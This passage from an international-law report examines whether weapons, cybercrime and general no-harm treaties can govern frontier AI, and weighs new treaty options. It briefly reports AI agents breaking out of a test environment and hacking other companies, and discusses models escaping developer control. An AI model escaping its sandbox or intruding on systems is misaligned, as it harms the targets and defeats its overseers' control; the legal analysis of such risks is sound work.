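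Scher and colleagues also rely on interpretation in two places. They suggest that the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", might cover someone who reports a secret AI project, though they think states might need to amend or supplement it. They also base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. This reading is much more ambitious, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one. Parties to the new agreement could promise not to treat a pre-emptive strike as aggression, but a state outside it would not be bound by that promise, and Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter duties priority over other treaties. The harshest measure in the draft would therefore depend on a disputed interpretation even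 after states had signed it.

Interpretation can also make an AI restriction hard to leave. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention can withdraw on three months' notice, but only from the whole convention. If the parties agreed that it restricted some kinds of AI development, a government that later changed its mind could not drop the AI restriction and keep the ban on germ weapons. It would more likely stay in and dispute the interpretation. An end date of the kind Finke recommends would have to be written into the treaty's text.

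### Interpretation first, then a framework convention

Some lawyers would interpret existing treaties first and negotiate new ones later. Dias and Sagoo argue for starting with existing law, which still allows for a new treaty once states know what is missing. While states negotiate, existing treaties can govern at least some conduct through interpretation. A framework convention suits this order because governments can agree on general duties before they settle the details.

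As Villalobos and Maas explain, states first conclude a general treaty that sets objectives, commits the parties to broad duties such as adopting policies or taking measures, and creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat. These duties are binding as soon as the treaty enters into force. The parties then negotiate protocols with specific obligations. Normally, only parties to the original treaty can join a protocol. For the ozone layer, the 1985 Vienna Convention created the framework and the 1987 Montreal Protocol set limits on harmful chemicals.

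Villalobos and Maas prefer this to what they call the piecemeal approach, in which states regulate one problem without setting up a process for reaching later agreements. They fear that piecemeal treaties on AI would split along political lines. The United States and its allies might write one about model safety that did not threaten their lead, while China and countries that felt excluded wrote another about sharing benefits and strictly controlling risk. They also think that governments would have to regulate a technology they do not yet understand, and that a single detailed treaty could lock in their mistakes for decades because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

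Other framework conventions have a less encouraging record than the ozone convention. The Montreal Protocol entered into force about four months after its parent convention did. For the climate convention, the gap was eleven years for the Kyoto Protocol and twenty-two for the Paris Agreement, and for the biodiversity convention's two protocols it was ten and twenty-one. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's explanation that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. The long deadlock over a protocol on autonomous weapons fits this pattern. States may also treat the convention's vague minimum requirements as all they need to do, or ratify the convention and refuse the protocols.

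Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed duties wherever states already agree. They think these might include a ban on some highly advanced systems. The convention would also list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An international body would be able to verify compliance from the start, and access to markets or AI benefits could depend on meeting the treaty's standards. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste took a similar approach, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. States may not agree on enough to fill the detailed part of an AI convention. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but governments can support that phrase while disagreeing about what to prohibit.

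Finke thinks AI moves too fast for governments to postpone binding limits until they know more, as the 1985 ozone convention did. In Finke's version of the ozone model, the limits apply from the first day and the parties decide later on the conditions for lifting them. This would protect better against a rapid advance, but the parties would have to accept the most contentious part, the limits, at the start. A framework convention normally lets them avoid that.

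Interpretation is also useful after a framework convention enters into force, because the conference of the parties meets regularly and can agree on new readings of the text. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, as Scher and colleagues note, but have adapted it through consensus at review conferences. An AI convention that began with general duties could develop in the same way. Governments that had already agreed how existing law applies to AI could write those readings into the convention. A convention that only repeated them, however, would have the weakness that Villalobos and Maas see in the Council of Europe's treaty.

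### Political backing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, put the total at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

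The signatories think that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

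They do not ask for a treaty, a pause or a slowdown now. They propose no threshold or inspections, and they do not choose between new law and existing law. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Some coverage went further than the letter. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire report, reported that the staff had urged Washington to slow AI development. A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was much blunter, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. It attracted more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

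The 2026 letter's request is closest to the first stage that Scher and colleagues suggest, in which the United States and China begin verification research, share limited information and make a joint declaration, all before either accepts a limit. Better verification would make a treaty easier to negotiate, so the letter helps the case for new agreements without endorsing one.

Some company leaders have individually discussed slowing AI development. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment earlier that July and hacked at least two other companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the World Economic Forum earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international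 agreement was feasible, according to Finke.

### Would the great powers agree?

Many people share that doubt. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would work only if the United States and China joined, and Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to halt development. Scholefield and colleagues also cite researchers who think economic and geopolitical rivalry rules out a treaty for now and prefer non-binding declarations.

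A treaty among only willing states would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

But the great powers would also have to agree to any binding reinterpretation of a treaty they belong to, and the United States and China are parties to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions. Both governments would probably object to a reading that restricted their leading companies. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so other states could not simply ask the Court to impose such a reading.

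Interpretation is the easier way to get modest commitments from the great powers. A government can accept that an old duty covers AI-assisted weapons work without ratifying anything new, whereas a US president normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. Interpretation has no such advantage for a cap on AI training, because a government that would refuse to sign the cap would also refuse to read it into an older text.

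A new treaty can also offer its parties something in return for restraint. The US government can already restrain its own companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But Washington has no way to know that Chinese developers would stop as well, and Beijing has no way to know that American developers would. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would place each government's inspectors in the other's data centres and limit the trade in AI chips to states that join.

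## Whether the weapons and cybercrime treaties reach frontier AI

Treaties on weapons of mass destruction and computer crime are a good starting point for governments that want to apply existing law to frontier AI, because they deal with the kinds of misuse that safety researchers most often warn about. Four instruments already bind large numbers of states: the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention). The UN adopted its own convention against cybercrime in 2024. None of the five mentions AI, so interpreters have to decide whether the wording covers developing, releasing or using a frontier model, and whether the duties fall on states, companies or individuals.

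### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to a summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It supplemented the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Finke counts 189 parties to the convention.

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. It applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers any pathogen intended for hostile use, whether it was designed with a frontier model or taken from nature.

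Article I also prohibits weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use the agents for hostile purposes. A frontier model is not an agent or a toxin, and it could count as equipment only if it were designed for that hostile use. Software that an army built to plan the release of a pathogen might qualify, but a general-purpose model would not, even if it had extensive knowledge of virology. A state therefore cannot legally use a frontier model in a biological weapons programme, because the programme is illegal, but Article I does not restrict the model itself.

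Article III bars a party from transferring the prohibited items to "any recipient whatsoever" and from assisting, encouraging or inducing "in any way" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. "In any way" is broad enough to include technical advice, and it should make no difference whether the advice comes from a scientist or from a model that a government runs. But the ban on assistance does not mention individuals or terrorist groups. Review conferences have partly closed this gap by affirming that the article covers any recipient at international, national or subnational level. The duty still falls only on states, so when a private company supplies the help, its government has not assisted anyone unless it directed or controlled the company.

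Article IV is more useful because it makes each state responsible for what private people do. A party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, acquisition or retention of the prohibited items within its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. The drafters did not limit these measures to particular techniques, and what is necessary can change with the threat. But a state has to prevent people from making weapons, not from making tools that might help, and the duty depends on where the weapon-maker is. If a model built in one country helps somebody make a weapon in another, Article IV applies most clearly to the second country, which may have had no say in the model's release.

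### What review conferences have added

The parties have reviewed the convention roughly every five years since 1980, and Article XII requires them to take new scientific and technological developments into account. At most conferences they have adopted a final declaration that goes through the treaty article by article. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), published by UNIDIR, treats the adoption of "additional understandings and agreements" as one purpose of these meetings. The convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, uses the phrase for statements that interpret a provision or give guidance on carrying it out. Because the parties adopt the declarations by consensus, a clear statement of what an article means can count as a subsequent agreement.

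The best-known understanding concerns the use of biological weapons, which Article I does not list among the acts it prohibits. Iran proposed an amendment to add it. The 1996 conference instead reaffirmed that use nonetheless violates the convention, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. This required little reinterpretation, because an attacker can hardly use a biological weapon without first acquiring or retaining one, which Article I already forbids.

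Genetic engineering was still new when states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, and the 1986 review conference affirmed that Article I applied to it. Later conferences extended the statement to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields of science, which include computer science when it contributes to making a weapon. The parties have therefore in effect already agreed that the ban covers biological agents designed by AI, but they have not agreed on anything about the AI models.

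Their recent record is weaker. The conference that began in 2001 broke off after the United States rejected a draft protocol on verification, and it ended the next year without a declaration. In 2022 the parties agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention but could not agree on the usual article-by-article text, so the last full set of understandings dates from 2016. The working group was still meeting in December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it in a video message that the convention has no permanent body to assess scientific developments and no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

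Without a scientific body, governments have no agreed account of what models can do. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert assessment for governments, described a study in which language models outperformed 94 per cent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". A government that dislikes a proposed reading can use that uncertainty to argue that it is premature.

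### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose even more explicitly. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Toxic chemicals are chemicals that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their effect on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

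This definition works well for AI-assisted chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes studies in which researchers took AI tools built to design less toxic molecules and used them to design more toxic ones. If someone produced one of these new molecules as a poison for an attack, it would count as a chemical weapon without any amendment to the convention. The convention's schedules, by contrast, list particular chemicals for declaration and inspection, and the parties had to change them in 2019 to include the Novichok nerve agents, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

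The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits developing chemical weapons, and a person who uses software to design a molecule for an attack has arguably begun to develop one, even though a digital design is not itself a toxic chemical. A pharmaceutical company that uses the same software to find medicines has not. The treaty does not define "develop", so the parties could usefully agree on how it applies to work that is still entirely on a computer.

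The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids parties to assist "anyone", in any way, to do what it prohibits, which is a wider rule than the one for biological weapons. Article VII also requires each government to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that a party may not do, and to pass criminal laws for this purpose. A government would therefore have to punish a company on its territory that knowingly used its model to help a customer make a nerve agent. The convention does not specify how much the company must know about the customer's plans, which is the hard question for a developer with millions of users.

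The purpose test can also complicate safety research. The *International AI Safety Report* predicts that treaty commitments will constrain direct tests of whether AI design tools could help make toxin weapons. Both conventions permit work for protective purposes, so a laboratory could in principle produce a tiny sample to test whether a model's suggestion worked, but it would have to justify the type and amount of toxin. A shared understanding of what counts as protective testing would help developers and government institutes that evaluate models.

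The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention are also better equipped to reach such an understanding. Their treaty provides for a scientific advisory board and an inspectorate, and in 2021 they settled by majority vote a dispute over how the treaty applies to the use of aerosolised drugs in law enforcement.

### Resolution 1540 and "related materials"

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the discovery of a private network that sold nuclear technology. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds every UN member, including the few that have not joined the two conventions.

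Paragraph 2 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or assisting an attempt to do so. This fills the gap left by the short list in Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention. Every state must impose criminal penalties on anyone who uses a frontier model to work on such a weapon, or who knowingly helps.

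Paragraph 3 requires states to establish controls, including export controls, over "related materials", which the resolution defines as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that are needed to run the model, could count as "technology". But the definition includes only items that are covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or that appear on a national control list.

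This condition lets governments include models without changing the resolution. One of the arrangements is the Australia Group, about forty governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items. If its members listed a type of model, they could treat it as a related material. A state could do the same with its own list. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed the weights of the largest closed models under export control, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

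Listing also has limits. On the more natural reading, each state must control only what its own list and commitments cover, so an American listing would not oblige China to do anything. Export controls also usually exempt information in the public domain. The Australia Group exempts public-domain technology, and the American rule of 2025 did not apply to models whose weights were already public. A company might therefore need a licence to sell its weights to one foreign buyer but not to publish them for everyone.

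The Vienna Convention's rules do not directly govern Security Council resolutions. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the ICJ wrote that these rules may provide guidance, but that an interpreter may also have to consider statements by Council members, related resolutions and later practice. The Council could clarify that "technology" includes model weights, if no permanent member vetoed it.

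### How the Budapest Convention absorbed new techniques

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalize certain conduct and to help one another investigate it. The Council of Europe's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) lists offences ranging from illegal access and interference with data or systems to computer-related fraud. Police can also use the convention's procedural powers to secure electronic evidence of any crime, which could include a suspect's chatbot conversations in a biological weapons case.

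The drafters mostly described offences by what the offender does to a system rather than by the technique used. Article 5, for example, covers seriously hindering a computer system by entering, transmitting or damaging data. It does not mention distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with requests, but they can fall under it because they hinder a system by transmitting data to it.

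The committee of the convention's parties began issuing guidance notes in December 2012 to explain such links. According to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025), they show how specific articles apply to particular problems and reflect "the common understanding of the Parties". An early note confirmed that "computer system" includes smartphones and tablets, which were rare or unknown to consumers in 2001. Five more notes, on botnets, identity theft, denial-of-service attacks, attacks on critical infrastructure and malware, came before the plenary of June 2013 (Council of Europe, *T-CY Plenaries*). A note on police access to data stored abroad, an issue that touches on sovereignty, took until December 2014. By November 2025 the committee had adopted fourteen notes, including ones on ransomware and election interference.

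No parliament had to ratify the notes. They work because the conduct already fits the offence, and the committee only has to confirm it. They are the best available precedent for bringing the criminal use of AI under an old treaty, but a limited one, because the committee cannot use a note to create an offence.

None of the fourteen guidance notes is about AI, and the June 2026 plenary did not add one. In December 2024 the committee set up a working group to study how the convention applies to offences that people commit against AI systems or with them. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) lists new guidance notes as a possible result. It takes its definition of an AI system from the Council's 2024 AI convention, so the working group is using a newer treaty to help interpret an older one.

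The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that in June 2026 the committee extended the group's mandate to the end of October and asked for the finished study at its October plenary. The committee allowed nearly two years for a study that might recommend drafting a note, whereas in 2013 it produced five notes in about six months. The committee also depends on voluntary contributions, and the project that supports its work had funding only until January 2027.

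The Council of Europe has nevertheless indicated what the study is likely to conclude. Its summary of a June 2025 conference (Council of Europe) concluded that the convention's offences and tools for cooperation are likely to apply to a variety of AI-related scenarios. In June 2026 the committee and the one that monitors the Council's treaty on protecting children adopted a joint statement on AI-generated child abuse material. Article 9 of the Budapest Convention already covers "realistic images representing a minor", which includes images not made with a camera. But Article 9 also lets a party opt out of that part of the definition through a reservation, which a joint statement cannot cancel.

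A note could easily cover many other cases. A person who uses a model to write fraudulent emails still commits fraud. Someone who breaks into a developer's network to steal a frontier model's weights commits illegal access, and someone who corrupts its training data interferes with data. The convention therefore helps protect frontier models as well as punish their misuse.

Developers are much harder to reach. Article 6 covers people who make or distribute hacking tools, but only if the tool is "designed or adapted primarily" for the convention's offences and the person intends a criminal use. These conditions exclude a general-purpose model but would cover a version that somebody has retrained to write malware and sells to criminals.

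Intent is also an obstacle when a model acts without instructions. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026. A person who did the same deliberately would have committed illegal access under Article 2, but if nobody intended the intrusions, the convention does not require any state to treat them as a crime. Article 12 makes companies liable for failures of supervision only when a person under the company's authority has committed an offence for its benefit.

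### The UN cybercrime convention

ChatGPT had been public for well over a year when UN negotiators finished their draft cybercrime convention, published in August 2024 (United Nations, 2024). The draft's core offences still follow the Budapest Convention closely. Like its Budapest counterpart, Article 11, on misuse of devices, covers a program only if it was designed or adapted primarily for committing an offence, and it also requires criminal intent.

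The new offences do not change much for AI developers. One forbids sharing intimate images without the consent of the person shown, but it defines them as recordings that were private at the time, which fits AI-generated fakes badly. Article 4 creates no offences of its own, but it is more relevant. It requires states to ensure that conduct they must criminalise under other UN conventions is also a crime when committed through a computer system. This writes technology neutrality into a binding text, and it shows that treaty drafters can include it where they want it.

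A lawyer could argue that the drafters did not mention AI because they thought their general terms already covered it, or because they decided not to regulate its developers. Both explanations are probably true, since the general terms cover offenders who use AI, and nothing in the text imposes duties on the companies that build it.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. States can sign it until 31 December 2026, and it will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. By September 2026 it had 85 signatories, according to *85 States Have Signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026, in Russian), an article from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Kazakhstan's president signed a law ratifying it in December, RAPSI reported, but the convention is not yet in force.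 The Budapest committee has called for states to apply the UN and Budapest conventions consistently, since many will belong to both.

### Publishing the weights of a dangerous model

Suppose a private company publishes the weights of a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone can copy the model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. A man in another country then uses the model to solve a problem he had failed to solve before, and produces a small quantity of a dangerous pathogen for an attack.

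The easiest case is a person who uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention does not bind him directly, but Article IV requires each member state to prohibit what he did on its territory, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit it. A country that had no such law, or made no effort to enforce it, would be in breach.

The company has probably breached nothing. The convention does not bind companies. Resolution 1540 requires states to punish those who assist a weapon-maker, but criminal laws on assistance normally require knowledge or intent, and the company had never heard of the man. The Budapest Convention does not make the company liable either, because making a pathogen is not a computer crime and the model is not mainly a hacking tool. It would only help the police obtain evidence.

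The treaties are difficult to apply to the company's home state. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention would cover the state only if it had given the help itself, and it only allowed a private company to publish. Article IV requires it to prevent the making of weapons on its own territory, but this weapon was made abroad. Resolution 1540 requires it to control related materials, but model weights are not on its control list. A lawyer could argue that effective measures against proliferation must include control over the release of such models. The home state would answer that weights fall outside the resolution's definition of what it has to control.

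Different facts would change the result:

- If the man lived in the company's home state, Article IV would apply there. The question would be whether checking the model before release was a "necessary" measure, and the answer might depend on what the government knew about its abilities.
- If a government laboratory had published the weights, the state itself would have given the help. Its best defence under Article III would be that it did not know of any weapon-maker and did not mean to assist one.
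- If the man had made a chemical weapon, the home state would also face the wider ban on assisting "anyone" and the duty to forbid companies to give such assistance. The company's lack of knowledge would still protect it in most legal systems.

So in the original version, a frontier model has contributed to a biological weapon, and the man may be the only one who has broken a rule. The parties could narrow this gap by agreeing on what Article IV requires.

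### A sentence for the 2027 review conference

The next opportunity is the Tenth Review Conference, which a UN brochure on the convention dates to 2027. The parties could adopt this sentence:

> The Conference affirms that the necessary measures under Article IV include measures to prevent AI models from giving anyone within a State Party's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control, substantial help in making the items specified in Article I.

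The sentence refers to AI models, not only frontier models, because specialised tools matter too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries.

There is a good case that this interprets the treaty rather than modifying it. "Necessary measures" is a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, so it passes the test that the ICJ applied to *comercio*. The aim is still to prevent weapons from being made, and each state can still choose its own measures, such as pre-release testing, user monitoring or criminal penalties. Article IV does not mention laboratory security either, yet review conferences have treated it as part of implementing the article. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Common Understandings Reached During the 2007–2010 Intersessional Process* (2011) records that the parties also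 spent years discussing how to improve national laws and their enforcement.

An opponent would reply that Article IV has never required a state to keep knowledge away from people. Textbooks and university courses also help people who misuse them, and nobody thinks the convention obliges governments to censor them. On this view, the sentence would create a new duty to regulate information. The word "substantial" partly answers the objection, because a model that corrects a particular person's mistakes step by step does more than a textbook can, but it also leaves governments much to disagree about later.

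The sentence would not cover the man abroad. Adding "or anywhere else" would, but it would remove the territorial limit from Article IV, and a state that had not agreed could fairly call that a modification. The same applies to a ban on publishing weights or a computing threshold for testing.

A single objection would prevent consensus even on the narrower sentence. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia has accused the United States, as Finke records. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality" (Lewis, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). The proposed sentence would require much less than a new agreement, since every party already accepts the duty it explains, but the accusers and the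 accused would still have to agree on its wording.

Any text on AI would also have to compete with other concerns. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a UNIDIR commentary, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must address threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. A sentence about AI might therefore do better as part of a wider package.

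### Training, internal use and loss of control

All these texts attach duties to a weapon or a crime, and a company that trains a more capable model has not yet made a weapon or committed a crime. If someone trained a model specifically to design a biological weapon, the training would be part of developing the weapon and the bans would apply, but ordinary frontier training has a peaceful purpose. A company can also keep a model to itself and use it to automate its own research, and no instrument discussed here requires it even to tell its government that the model exists.

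These treaties are least suited to loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The cybercrime offences require human intent. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention does not, so a state would have to try to stop a pathogen from being made on its territory even if an AI system had started the work unasked. But that duty would cover only the pathogen, and nothing would oblige the state to prevent the loss of control itself or to act if the system did other kinds of harm.

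| Conduct | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A state uses a model in a biological or chemical weapons programme | Covered | Both conventions ban the programme, whatever its tools. |
| A person uses a model to make such a weapon | Covered | The conventions and Resolution 1540 require states to make this a crime. |
| A company knowingly helps that person | Covered | Resolution 1540 requires penalties for assistance, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention for chemical weapons. |
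| A person uses a model for hacking or fraud, or steals its weights | Covered in states party to the Budapest Convention | The offences do not depend on the technique. |
| A person retrains a model mainly for hacking and sells it for that purpose | Covered in states party to the Budapest Convention | Article 6 covers tools that people adapt for crime and distribute with criminal intent. |
| A government publishes weights that could help make a weapon | Arguable | The state gives the help itself, but may not know of or intend any misuse. |
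| A company publishes such weights and someone in its home state misuses them | Arguable | The answer depends on which measures are "necessary" under Article IV. |
| A company publishes such weights and someone abroad misuses them | Mostly out of reach | Article IV is territorial, and Resolution 1540 helps only if control lists include the weights. |
| A company trains a more capable model | Out of reach | Training for a peaceful purpose is neither a weapon nor a crime. |
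| A company uses an unreleased model internally | Out of reach | No text requires disclosure, testing or limits. |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Out of reach, except for any weapon it makes | The cybercrime offences require intent, and the weapons treaties concern only weapons. |

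## Whether general duties to prevent harm reach AI developers

The weapons and cybercrime treaties do not cover most of what frontier developers do. Customary law imposes a much broader duty on states to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. Between April 2024 and July 2025, three international courts applied this duty, or similar treaty duties, to greenhouse gas emissions. If the same reasoning covers AI, a government that hosts a frontier developer already owes other countries some supervision of that company.

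### Harm that crosses a border

The leading early case concerned a private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphurous fumes crossed the border and damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence was clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage the company had caused.

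The ICJ stated the principle more broadly in its 1949 ruling on British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Later cases developed the principle mainly in relation to environmental harm. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a shared river, the ICJ said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

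The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence, so a state must take the measures reasonably expected of it but does not guarantee the result. It is not responsible for an accident at a company it supervised properly. It may be in breach if it ignored a serious risk, even if no harm followed, because the ICJ requires damage for reparation but not for responsibility.

### Three rulings on climate change

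The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, does not mention the environment. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that heatwaves endangered their health and that Switzerland was doing too little about its emissions. The European Court of Human Rights had long held that Article 8, on private and family life, protects people from serious pollution. Here it extended that protection to the serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being. It held that states therefore have a duty to regulate, which includes setting a carbon budget or an equivalent limit, adopting interim targets and keeping to them. Switzerland had no such budget and had missed its 2020 target, so the Court found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. Judge Eicke dissented, arguing that the majority had exceeded the permissible limits of evolutive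 interpretation.

Six weeks later, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered a request from a commission of small island states. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention climate change either, but it defines marine pollution broadly, as people directly or indirectly introducing harmful "substances or energy" into the sea. The tribunal reasoned that carbon dioxide is a substance and heat is energy, that emissions put both into the ocean through the atmosphere, and that the resulting warming and acidification do harm. It therefore concluded that emissions are pollution and that the convention's duty to take all necessary measures against pollution applies to them.

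ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) reports that the judges agreed unanimously on every reply. They held that the standard of diligence was stringent because the harm could be serious and irreversible, and that it could be even stricter where pollution reached other states. They looked to the best available science and the climate treaties, including the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, to decide which measures were necessary. The EJIL: Talk! blog post *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes that the tribunal addressed what states must do but not the consequences of a breach.

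The ICJ gave its own opinion in July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Some states had argued that the no-harm duty covers only direct cross-border damage, such as the Trail smelter fumes, and not a cumulative global process. The Court cited its 1996 statement that the duty also protects areas beyond national control, and concluded that the duty applies to the climate. It set a stringent standard of diligence. What diligence requires usually depends on each state's circumstances, but the judges thought they could set a general standard here because the risk was "indisputably established" and threatened every state.

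Some high-emitting countries had also argued that the climate treaties took precedence over the general rules, according to *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), a report by the sustainable development institute IISD. The ICJ rejected this, finding no sign that the parties wanted to exclude the ordinary rules on state responsibility. As supporting evidence, it cited interpretive declarations that several states had made when joining the treaties, which said that those rules still applied. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), this was only the fifth unanimous ICJ advisory opinion in nearly 80 years.

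Dias and Sagoo fear that a weak AI treaty would displace stronger general law. After the ruling on precedence, a government would find it harder to argue that a treaty had this effect, unless the treaty showed that its parties meant to exclude the general law.

### The argument from precaution and the right to life

By the time of these rulings, climate scientists had settled the main questions of fact. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states must regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists at all, and claim only that its probability is not zero.

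Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Under its best-known form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States adopted the principle to protect the environment and have since applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it has become a general principle of international law, broad enough to cover dangerous technologies.

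That conclusion is open to dispute. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the legal debate about the principle's status was still going on, and some scholars confine it to the environment; Druzin and colleagues cite both. Lawyers also disagree about what the principle does:

- On the weakest reading, it permits states to act without obliging them to. This would still help a government defend restrictions on AI against a trade complaint, since WTO judges have accepted that a health measure may rest on a respected minority view among scientists.
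- On the strongest reading, developers would have to prove that a model is safe before they release it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, because developers know most about their own products, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*.
- Between the two is the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion, under which a state fails in its diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The ICJ agreed with this in its climate opinion, but described precaution as a guide to what diligence requires and not as a separate duty.

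Druzin and colleagues then turn to human rights law, mainly the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. As with privacy, states must protect people from threats that companies create. The threat can also be non-human, and the European Court has applied the equivalent duty to a natural disaster. The Human Rights Committee, an expert body whose readings of the Covenant are influential but not binding, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and considers that a state can violate the right even if no one dies. For dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near homes, the European Court expects rules on "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". Druzin and colleagues think states have a duty to regulate AI development in the same way.

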